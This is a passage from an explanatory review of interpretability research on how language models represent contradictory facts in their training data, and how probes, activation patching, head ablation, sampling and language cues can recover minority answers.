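They continued training GPT-2 XL, OPT-2.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-4B, four open models with 1.2 to 4 billion parameters, on all 3,000 biographies. They trained a second copy of each model on biographies of the same 2,000 people, with the contradictory ones removed. The main difference between the two copies is therefore that only the first was trained on contradictory biographies for half the people.

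In the published example, the prompt repeats the biography up to the words "University of". Both versions share this opening, so the prompt contains no clue about which one comes next, and a model that matches frequencies should give each university 50%.

### The rise in entropy at layer 40

In GPT-2 XL, whose 48 layers are numbered 0 to 47, the average entropy of the lens prediction falls similarly in both copies of the model through the middle layers. From layer 40, entropy keeps falling toward 0 in the conflict-free copy but rises toward 1 in the copy trained on contradictions. The other three models show a similar pattern.

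Pham and colleagues do not state the base of the logarithm, so it is unclear what an entropy of 1 means. An even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. If the curve is in bits, a 50/50 split would produce a rise toward 1. If it is in nats, two answers alone could not reach 1, and the model would have to assign noticeable probability to other tokens, as in a 43/43/14 split.

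The paper's output probabilities suggest that the reported entropy is more likely in bits than nats. In GPT-2 XL, the first university or employer was on average only 1.7 percentage points more probable than the second, but the gap between them, regardless of which was more probable, averaged 27 points. If the two versions share all the probability, the average entropy must be between 0.73 and 0.95 bits, or 0.51 and 0.66 nats.

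Many of the training experiments reported only averages over facts, which can hide collapse onto different versions for different people. A model that collapsed this way would show a difference of nearly 100 points for each person, but the average difference here was 27 points. With that average, at most 30% of the people can have a difference of 90 points or more (a 95/5 split). GPT-2 XL therefore kept both versions of most of these facts in its output probabilities, though often not at exactly 50/50. With two other wordings of the prompt, the average difference was about 36 points.

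The evidence on where the competition begins is weaker. Pham and colleagues suggest that the model's prediction forms early and that the conflicting version affects it only in the last layers. But low entropy at layer 39 shows only that the lens gives some token a high probability, and that token need not be either university. They also found that attention layers add most to the probability of the two answers from about layer 21 onward, well before the entropy curves separate. Both versions could also be present earlier in a form that the lens can't decode.

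The measurements also cover only the last token of the prompt. A network may retrieve facts about Cavalli while it processes his name and copy them to the last token later. In that case, the conflict would already exist before the late layers, where the two versions would reach the last token.

### Flipping the answer

Pham and colleagues limited patching to the people for whom the contradictory copy gave the second version, which was 486 to 503 of the 1,000, depending on the model. Greedy decoding therefore chose each version about equally often. The researchers then replaced the activations of one attention layer and counted how often the answer flipped to the first version.

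In ordinary patching, the replacement activations came from the same model's run on another person, who had only one biography and whose university or employer matched the one in the first version. In *cross-model patching*, they came from the conflict-free copy's run on the original person. The researchers also applied cross-model patching to models trained on DynamicQA, the questions based on Wikipedia edit histories. The table gives the percentage of answers that flipped when they patched either the best single layer or the 30 attention heads that contributed most to the second version.

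| Model | Best layer, ordinary, fictional people | Best layer, cross-model, fictional people | Best layer, cross-model, DynamicQA | 30 heads, cross-model, fictional people | 30 heads, cross-model, DynamicQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 23.5% | 21.4% | 14.1% | 68.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 72.6% | 61.9% | 42.5% | 80.5% | 52.6% |
| OPT-2.7B | 64.9% | 66.5% | 30.3% | 97.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.6% | 58.6% | 27.4% | 92.1% | 35.4% |

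The best layer to patch was always near the end of the network, such as layer 14 of 16 in Llama. Selecting heads worked better than patching a whole layer, partly because the selected heads can come from several layers. GPT-2 XL probably scored low because 30 heads are a smaller share of its 1,200 than of Llama's 512.

A small change can flip the answer when the two versions are nearly tied. Patching layer 44 of GPT-2 XL with activations for the first version raised that version's average lead from 1.7 to only 7.3 points. A shift of that size would rarely change the answer in a 95/5 split. The flip rates therefore describe balanced conflicts, and the experiment included no fact with a majority version.

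It is also unclear how much the flips depend on conflict between biographies. The late layers carry the name the model is about to produce, so inserting activations that carry a different name might change the answer even for people with only one biography. Applying the same patches to questions about those people would show whether the layers work differently when two biographies conflict.

Pham and colleagues point to pretraining as a possible cause of the lower rates on DynamicQA, because the real names had already appeared there an unknown number of times. The scoring may also contribute, since they compared the complete answer on DynamicQA but only the first token for the fictional people. Although DynamicQA's subjects are real, the researchers still created the conflicts through fine-tuning. They took Wikipedia passages, replaced the answer with the dataset's alternative, and trained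 the models on both versions.

### Separate circuits for each version

A network might have a general *circuit* (a group of components that together perform one task) that compares contradictory versions and picks one. Alternatively, one set of components might retrieve town A and another town B, with the stronger signal determining the answer. Pham and colleagues favour the second account but say their evidence is not conclusive.

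To look for a general circuit, the researchers patched only the heads that ranked among the top contributors to either answer for at least half the people. To look for separate circuits, they took the top 30 heads for each answer and removed those on both lists, leaving heads specialised for one answer.

| Model | Specialised heads per fact, fictional people | Specialised heads per fact, DynamicQA | Widely shared heads patched | Flips from shared heads, fictional people | Flips from shared heads, DynamicQA |
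|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 13.4 | 10.6 | 5 | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.5 | 5.0 | 27 | 46.9% | 29.3% |
| OPT-2.7B | 13.9 | 7.1 | 14 | 33.1% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.3 | 5.3 | 24 | 51.5% | 14.2% |

The widely shared heads flipped fewer answers than the heads chosen separately for each person, which is weak evidence against a single circuit. In Qwen3, a fixed set of 24 heads still flipped half the fictional people's answers. In GPT-2 XL, only five heads met the criterion, so the patch was much smaller than in the main test. The researchers note that a finer search could still find a shared circuit.

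The best evidence for separate circuits comes from switching off attention heads. Setting the top 30 heads for the second version to zero flipped 43 to 65% of the answers about fictional people. Switching off only the specialised heads raised the range to 67 to 99%. Some heads therefore support one version but not the other, and removing them leaves the other version intact. On DynamicQA, however, switching off only the specialised heads was slightly or considerably less effective in all four models.

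However, in every model more than half of the top heads for one answer were also top heads for the other, perhaps because some heads raise the probability of every university. According to the abstract, specialised heads are "far more common" in synthetic conflicts, but the averages are 1.3 to 2 times those for DynamicQA.

A specialised head may also promote a name in general rather than encode a fact about one person. The dataset has only 25 universities, so many people share each one, and a head that promotes "Uk" might do so for all of Ukopnwm's students. The most successful intervention is similarly ambiguous. It took the heads that contributed most to the first version and multiplied their output by five, which flipped 84 to 99% of the answers about fictional people. The researchers had selected those heads because they raised the first answer's score, so amplifying them was likely to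 raise it further.

The experiments leave out the network's MLP layers, which earlier research has linked to the recall of facts. The training also differs from ordinary pretraining. GPT-2 XL was trained on the biographies 40 times, whereas a web corpus mentions an obscure person in a few scattered documents with different wording. Pham and colleagues warn that conflicts from fine-tuning may not resemble those that arise in pretraining.

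### When a probe and the output disagree

Probes often classify statements as true or false more accurately than the model's own answers do. This has led to claims that models contain knowledge they don't express. If so, a model that always answers A might still internally represent B as possible, or even as correct.

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined this gap in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, an open model with about 6 billion parameters. They asked each model questions with two possible answers and compared its output probabilities with the predictions of a linear probe on its final layer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on general yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and short factual claims (CREAK).

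| Dataset | GPT-2 XL output | GPT-2 XL probe | GPT-J output | GPT-J probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| SciQ | 76.1 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CREAK | 51.1 | 63.5 | 50.4 | 71.0 |

They then sorted the disagreements between the probe and the output by how confident each was. If the model confidently represented the truth internally but confidently output a falsehood, there should be many cases in which the probe was confident in the right answer and the output was confident in the wrong one. Such cases were common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many mistakes. The models' outputs were close to guessing on CREAK, and the researchers think a better prompt would probably change the pattern.

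More often, the probe, the output or both were uncertain. In some cases, the output was confidently wrong and the probe was near 50/50. The probe scored better on these questions because its confidence was better calibrated, not because it had found a definite answer that was missing from the output. In other cases, the probe and the output were reliable on different questions, and a weighted average of the two was more accurate than the probe alone in four of the six comparisons.

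The probe also had an advantage because it was trained on labelled examples and the model was not. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct answers, the model's outputs beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe remained 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ.

If a probe gave A a 60% probability as Venning's birthplace while the model's output gave it 99%, the gap alone would not be evidence of the thirty documents that name B. The probe may have learned that the model is often wrong about obscure birthplaces, and so may give lower probabilities for all of them.

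Information that a probe finds inside a network may also be present in the output probabilities. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 1,200 logical conclusions to check, half of them invalid. It answered yes every time, but generally favored "yes" more strongly when the conclusion was valid. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, while the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no" alone reached 0.89. Requiring a larger logit difference to count an answer as yes raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage in AUC shrank to 0.008.

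These were logic problems, but the method also applies to disputed facts. If a model answers yes to both "Was Venning born in A?" and "Was she born in B?", an experimenter should compare the strength of each yes before looking for a hidden belief in the activations.

### What a truth probe may be tracking

Probes learn from labelled examples and can use any feature that distinguishes the labels. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each probe with a classifier that uses only features of the prompt, such as its length, its subject area and any year it mentions. A probe is evidence about the model only to the extent that it beats this classifier. A probe for disputed facts could simply be detecting the topic, because questions about borders or religion look different from questions about chemistry.

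Fierro and colleagues used a probe to distinguish facts that change from facts that last. The probe beat a classifier of this sort, though it detects only a type of question. It also worked on types of relation absent from its training data, and the popularity of the subjects could not explain its accuracy.

Another difficulty is that the true answer is usually also the one the model is expected to give. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) separates the two with a prompt that tells the model to give the opposite of the real answer. Factual and non-factual answers then switched sides along a direction in the activations that had previously separated them. The direction may therefore have tracked the expected answer rather than the true one. If the training text is divided, a probe based on such a direction might follow the majority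 answer, whether or not it is right.

A false version that many documents repeat may be especially hard to detect. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it associates with the subject. In a LLaMA model, detectors did well on false answers with no such association (AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93) but much worse on false answers that came from one (0.48 to 0.69). Even if B is the wrong town, thirty documents link it to Venning, so recalling it should look much like recalling a fact.

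### Training against what a model has already learned

In the experiment with two biographies, both versions were in the training data from the start. When contradictory text arrives after a model has learned one version, it can also affect what the model knows about unrelated facts. Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (*In Praise of Stubbornness*, 2025) taught GPT-2 models 2,000 facts and then trained them on 1,000 new ones that contradicted nothing. The small GPT-2 still answered about 93% of the original questions correctly. When the researchers next trained it on contradictions of the 1,000 newer facts, its accuracy on the unrelated 2,000 fell sharply. Restricting the changes to little-used parts of the network did not prevent the damage.

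An informal experiment with Llama 3 models of 3 and 8 billion parameters used a probe to look for similar side effects. The probe's direction was the difference between the average activations for true statements and for false ones. The experimenter then fine-tuned the models on 40,000 to 80,000 documents that supported one false claim, for example that bakers should put frozen butter in cake batter.

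Before this training, the 8-billion-parameter model's average probe reading was 0.90 for obviously true statements and 0.02 for obviously false ones, a difference of 0.88. Afterwards the difference was between 0.67 and 0.78, depending on the claim. Fine-tuning on two sets of ordinary conversations left the difference unchanged, but training on mathematical reasoning reduced it to 0.75, so a change of subject may have the same effect as falsehood.

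The experiment also tested whether firm prior beliefs resist change. Among statements related to the false claims, readings that started near 0 or 1 changed more than readings that started near 0.5. For statements that the false claim made more likely, the rank correlation between the initial reading and the change was −0.67.

Part of this pattern could be an artefact. Readings near 0 or 1 have little room to become more extreme, and random errors tend to move extreme readings toward the middle when they are measured again. Unrelated statements showed no such trend, which suggests that random errors do not fully explain the pattern. Even so, a confident reading on this probe gives little reason to expect that the model will retain a fact after training on text that contradicts it.

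After training, the probe's reading for the claim about cakes rose from 0.09 to 0.47 in the larger model. A reading near 0.5 could mean that the model's belief is divided between the old version and the new one, but it could equally mean that the probe no longer works well on that statement. The probe's scale is also not tied to shares of the training text.

### No probe for disputed as opposed to unknown facts

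A probe could be most useful for distinguishing a fact the documents dispute, such as Venning's birthplace, from one the model never learned, such as Ivo Marrable's. No published study appears to have trained a probe to do this. Ahdritz and colleagues instead used probes to predict where a larger model would be confident, and *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes a probe that detects a clash between a model's knowledge and a text in its prompt.

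The classifier that Clemente and colleagues built comes closer in one respect, because it has a category for unknown facts. It sorts sentences into familiar, new and conflicting ones using summary statistics of a model's activations and of its gradients, which indicate how training on a sentence would change the parameters. Its accuracy was 94.7% for a pretrained GPT-2 and 99.5% for one fine-tuned on the familiar facts. The new facts were about invented people and things, such as a speaker of a language called Sylvan, so the classifier may have recognized some of them by their unusual names. The conflict is also between a sentence and what the model has already learned, so once a model has learned both of Venning's birthplaces, either sentence might be classified as familiar.

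*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) comes closest to studying competing stored answers. It sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question at temperature 1 and grouped the questions by the results. In the "two competing" group, a right and a wrong answer each appeared at least five times, and their counts differed by no more than five. In the "many answers" group, the model gave more than ten different answers. The paper then tested how well a probe on the activations for the greedy answer could distinguish each group from all the others. In four models, the probe's AUC was 0.84 to 0.90 for the "many answers" group but only 0.61 to 0.68 for the "two competing" group.

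A model's activations clearly show when it is guessing among many answers, but only faintly show when it is split between two. The groups are defined by the model's answers, not by its training text. A model that has never learned Marrable's birthplace, but guesses between the two largest towns in his region, would also fall into the "two competing" group. The group also misses uneven disagreements. A model that matches a 70/30 split would give A about 21 times and B about 9 times, and its question would count as consistently right or consistently wrong, depending on where Venning was born.

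The fictional biographies used by Pham and colleagues could supply half of the data for a direct test. The other half would come from a group of people whose universities appear too rarely for the model to learn them. Researchers would have to match the two groups for output entropy, or the probe could succeed just by detecting how spread out the answers are. They would also have to use the same prompts for both groups and test a range of splits, not just 50/50.

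## Whether the minority answer can still be recovered

Suppose thirty of a hundred training documents name town B as the birthplace of Orla Venning, a fictional botanist, but a chat model always answers A. The model may have retained nothing about B, or it may still answer B when someone asks differently. The difference matters to a historian, who can recover B by asking the right question only if the model retained it in training.

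### Four grades of retrievability

A minority answer can be easy or hard to bring out. From easiest to hardest, the grades are:

- *Sampled*: the model gives B in some of its ordinary answers to a plain question, at temperature 1.
- *Cued*: the model gives B when the prompt names a source, date, language or viewpoint, without naming B.
- *Recognised*: the model does not produce B, but accepts it as correct when someone proposes it.
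- *Intervention only*: no prompt works, but B appears when researchers change the network's activations.

A prompt's wording alone can shift a model's answer. In the earlier example with encyclopedia articles and forum posts about Venning, a slangy opening raised the predicted probability of B from 30% to 74%. Dates can do the same for facts that change over time. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* found that a date in the prompt brought out the newer version.

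### How many samples a search needs

If a model gives the minority answer with probability p in each of n independent samples, the chance of seeing that answer at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Probability of B | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

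An answer with a probability of 1% has about a 90% chance of being absent from ten samples, and more than a one-in-three chance of being absent from a hundred. It takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The same formula gives the highest probability that B could plausibly have if no sample contains it. After ten samples, this limit is 26%, because ten samples would still miss an answer with that probability 5% of the time. The limit falls to 3% after a hundred samples and 0.3% after a thousand, so a small sample cannot show that a model has lost the minority answer.

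Finding B takes many more samples at lower temperatures. At a temperature of 0.5, a 99/1 split becomes about 99.99/0.01, and it would take about 29,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing B. With an open model, researchers can skip sampling and compute the probability of B directly.

Finding B in the samples doesn't prove that the model learned it from the thirty documents. A model that had learned only Venning's region, and spread its answers evenly across a hundred towns there, would also produce B 1% of the time.

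### When the prompt supplies the answer

Cues and proposals raise a further difficulty, because the model may get B from the prompt rather than from its training text. The clearest case is a prompt that states B. Marjanović and colleagues found that models often adopted an answer from a passage in the prompt, even for facts with no recorded competing answer. A model that tends to agree with users may also say yes to a leading question such as "Wasn't Venning born in B?", whichever town it names. Naming a viewpoint can also reveal the answer. Anyone can guess who owns the Spratly Islands "according to Vietnam" without having read about the dispute.

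To rule this out, experimenters need an equally plausible answer, C, which is a town in the same region, about as large and well known as B, that no training document connects with Venning. They run every test on both B and C. If the model accepts B in 80% of trials and C in 75%, the documents can account for only the 5-point difference. If a cue raises the probability of C as much as that of B, it has made the model less sure of A without retrieving anything about B.

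With invented facts, researchers can randomly choose, for each person, which town appears in the training text and which is held back. Differences in how plausible the towns are then cancel out over many people. Real facts are harder to use because researchers can rarely confirm that an answer is absent from the training text.

Asking the model about both a claim and its negation is a weaker safeguard. If the model agrees both that Venning was born in B and that she was not, it is just agreeing with whatever it is given. The check detects this, but it doesn't show whether the model would treat C any differently from B.

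### Changing the language of the question

Language is a convenient cue because translating a question keeps its content the same, while texts in different languages often take different sides. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) uses this cue to study territorial disputes. Its BorderLines dataset has 726 multiple-choice questions about 251 territories from a Wikipedia list. Each question asks, in one language, which claimant a territory belongs to. Every territory has a question in English and in the claimants' languages, and the dataset covers 49 languages. For 161 of the territories, the list names exactly one country in control.

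The table shows how often models named the controlling country. GPT-4 is the March 2023 version. In the last two rows, it was instructed to begin its answer with "As a UN peacekeeper" or "As a citizen of" the country whose language the question was written in.

| Model and prompt | Question in the controller's language | Question in other claimants' languages |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 7.1B (base model) | 71.6% | 36.9% |
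| BLOOMZ 7.1B (instruction-tuned) | 67.1% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 76.9% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4, UN peacekeeper | 74.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4, citizen | 80.6% | 60.3% |

With the plain prompt, the language of the question changed GPT-4's result by 14 points, so it usually gave the same answer in every language. The effect was much larger in BLOOM, an open multilingual model, but smaller in BLOOM's instruction-tuned version. These results fit the general tendency of post-training to narrow a model's answers, although the researchers scored BLOOM by the claimant it gave the highest probability and GPT-4 by its written answer.

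A cue can bring out an answer that the plain prompt does not. GPT-4 answered "Russia" when asked about Crimea in Russian and "Ukraine" when asked in Ukrainian, and mentioned the legal dispute both times. It answered "Israel" when asked about the Golan Heights in both Hebrew and Arabic with the plain prompt. When told to answer as a UN peacekeeper, it still answered "Israel" in Hebrew but switched to "Syria" in Arabic, even though the added words named no country.

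Every option in a BorderLines question is a real claimant, so the question itself supplies the minority answer and the model only has to choose. A model with no information about a territory could also pick the country whose language the question is in, and its answers would then change with the language in the same way. Researchers could test for this by asking about an invented islet and offering Spain and Morocco as the options. If the model gave the islet to Spain in Spanish and to Morocco in Arabic, a similar switch on Ceuta, a Spanish city that Morocco claims, would be no evidence of what the model learned about Ceuta from its training text. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) includes a related safeguard, testing models on undisputed factual questions in several languages before turning to East Asian disputes.

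*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) posed each proposition about tensions between the United States and China along with its reverse, so that a model's tendency to agree would cancel out. Across 19,712 responses, all 11 models, including the American ones, leaned more toward China in Mandarin than in English. Two models were equally prone to agree, but one was neutral and the other biased.

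The effect persists in models from 2026. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* put ten pairs of opposing statements about the war in Ukraine to GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 112 languages. The score, which runs from −100 to 100, is the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones. It was −70.5 in Ukrainian and −45.0 in Russian. The combined score was pro-Ukrainian in every language, but how strongly depended on the language.

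The weakest lean, −27.3, was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Sango text may be less favourable to Ukraine, but a model that understood Sango poorly and gave every statement a middling rating would also score closer to zero. The subtraction corrects for a general tendency to agree, but it can't distinguish between these two explanations. Most of the statements are also judgements about motives and justification, for which "majority answer" is less clearly defined than for a birthplace.

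### Recreating the source

A prompt can also imitate the document that contained the answer. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and asked it either to continue the sentence or to answer a question about it. They counted a fact as *encoded* if more than half of eight sampled answers were correct on either task. They counted it as *known* only if the model also answered four questions without the article, including two reversed questions that asked for the subject of the fact.

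GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33% of them without reasoning first. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only after four. Reasoning before answering let models recall 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. Rarity affected recall much more than encoding. In the strongest models, rare facts were only a few percentage points less likely than popular ones to be encoded, but often more than 25 points less likely to be recalled.

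These facts have one undisputed answer, and the researchers chose them to be hard to guess from the context. The method would suit Venning well. An experimenter could take a forum post that names B, give the model the text up to the town's name, and see whether the model completes it with B. That text would have to contain no clues to B, and the experimenter would compare the result with the probability of C.

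The threshold would have to change, though. Unless the context shifted its odds, a model that matches a 70/30 split would give B in more than half of eight samples only about 6% of the time, so B would almost always count as missing under the current threshold.

### Accepting an answer that the model no longer gives

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, compared how well models produce an answer with how well they verify one. They invented 150 facts in six subject areas, for example that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and wrote ten sentences stating each fact. They fine-tuned small (3 to 4 billion parameters) and larger (11 to 14 billion) instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families on these sentences alone. After each pass through the sentences, they asked the models which drug cures the disease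 and whether Hoibalbali does. To offset any tendency to agree, they asked the second question in two forms, "is this correct?" and "is this incorrect?".

In all eight models, verification improved before production. With enough training, production usually caught up, though in the smallest Phi-4 it never did. When the models were then trained on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts, production fell sharply, while verification declined more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in the larger models. An answer can therefore drop from *sampled* to *recognised* even if the model never trains on text that contradicts it.

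The researchers then updated the facts by putting a new answer in every training sentence. The models began to give the new answer and almost stopped giving the old one, but they still accepted both as correct. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. They plot the acceptance rates as curves but don't give the numbers.

The old answers may have been easier to retrieve than the curves suggest. The researchers asked one production question per fact after each pass. If each old answer had kept a probability of 1%, old answers would have appeared in only one or two of the 150 replies, which would look like zero on a chart.

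The update test also lacks the control with an unseen answer. Davidson and colleagues did ask whether Hoibalbali cures real diseases such as malaria, and the models' accuracy on such questions barely changed, so the models had not started to accept it as a cure for everything. The researchers did not test whether the models would accept any invented drug for Blue Striped Axzazari, because an imaginary drug for an imaginary disease has no clear right answer. But testing what a model has retained doesn't require a right answer, only evidence that the model accepts the old drug more often than one it has never encountered.

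Some indirect evidence suggests that it would. Fine-tuning raised the rate at which the models accepted the invented facts, but it could also have made them more likely to accept invented names in general.

The updates also differ from disagreement within a single corpus because the old and new versions came one after the other. The experiment is therefore closer to a case where a fact changed than to one where sources disagree about it.

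### The same tests on commercial models

Davidson and colleagues ran similar tests on OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 families. They asked the models for S&P 500 closing values, NBA game scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, and had them judge a true and a false version of each. The false versions were close to the truth, for example a closing value off by up to 2% or a game score off by 1 to 10 points. The table averages results across the three subjects, with the models set to low reasoning effort.

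| Model | Produced the right value | Accepted the true value | Rejected the false value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% |

The altered values are close to unseen answers, because few documents are likely to give a wrong score for a particular game. The control matters because GPT 5.4 failed to reject 36% of these false values, so a yes from this model is weak evidence that any document supported the answer. More reasoning raised its acceptance of true values from 82% to 90% but lowered its rejection of false ones from 64% to 61%.

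Davidson and colleagues consider a case where two people disagree about the score of a 2013 NBA game and one of them is right. On games from around that time, GPT 5.4 accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. If the two judgements are independent, it would accept both people's scores about 10% of the time (0.80 × 0.12). A model can therefore accept two incompatible answers even when only one of them was in its training text.

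They also looked for signs of superseded answers in Billboard's weekly chart of popular songs. They asked models whether a song had held a certain rank in a given week, when it had actually held that rank in a nearby week. For comparison, they asked the same about a random song from the top ten. GPT 5.4's odds of correctly rejecting the claim were about 42% lower for the nearby week's song than for the random one, and Gemini 3 Flash's were 37% lower. The effect was strongest for songs from one week away and had faded by five weeks.

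The effect remains after controlling for the comparison song. Since the charts do not contradict each other, the models may retain only a loose link between a song, a rank and a rough date. If old answers persisted after an update, songs from earlier weeks should have a stronger effect than songs from later weeks. GPT 5.4 showed that asymmetry, but Gemini 3 Flash was affected about equally by earlier and later songs.

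### Answers missing from a thousand samples

Some answers hardly ever appear in samples even though the model ranks them highly. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They drew 1,000 answers to each question at temperature 1 and added the correct answer if it had not appeared. They scored each answer in several ways, including the probability of generating it, the probability that the model would call it correct when asked, and the output of a linear probe on the model's activations.

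The measure was how often, for each question, a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one. The probe did better than every score based on output probabilities, with a relative advantage that averaged 40% and ranged from 14% in Llama 3 to 57% in Gemma 2. Asking the model to judge an answer always worked better than using the probability of generating it.

In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under stricter conditions, in which no correct answer appeared in any wording and the listed answer had a probability below 1%.

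One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and never produced "Volvo Buses". When prompted to judge the answers, it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score of 0.98. The probe correctly ranked "Volvo Buses" first, but with low confidence, giving it a score of only 0.47.

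The incorrect answers were the model's own samples, which makes them plausible to the model, but nobody checked whether they occurred in its training text. They also differ from the added answer, which the model had never produced. The probe is unlikely to be simply rewarding improbable answers, because its correct training examples were the model's top answers and its incorrect ones were sampled at a high temperature. A probe that had learned to detect probability from these examples would have ranked the added answer low. The missing test is to add an equally plausible wrong answer that the model had also never produced, and count how often the probe ranks it first.

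None of these facts was in dispute, and the probe learned to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. If B is false, a probe that works perfectly should classify it as incorrect, no matter how many documents name it. To find minority answers, researchers would have to train a probe to separate answers asserted in at least one document from answers asserted in none, using towns like C as the negative examples.

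An answer can also rank highly without the model generating it. When Gekhman and colleagues let the probe choose among the 1,000 samples, accuracy rose from 21.2% for greedy decoding to 23.7%. When they added the correct answer to the samples by hand, it rose to 32.0%. The difference comes from answers that the probe could pick out but the models had not generated.

Changing a model's activations can make it give a different answer, but the change itself may supply that answer. This may have happened when Pham and colleagues patched in activations. In their experiment with two biographies per person, the control would be to patch in activations for a university that neither biography gives. If the model names that university just as readily, the patch supplied the answer. Switching off the components that support answer A is less open to this objection, because it adds no information about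 answer B.

A successful intervention puts an answer in the *intervention only* grade only if sampling and prompting have already failed to recover it. Pham and colleagues' GPT-2 XL still assigned probability to both versions of most of the conflicting facts, so a few dozen samples at temperature 1 would usually have produced the other university.
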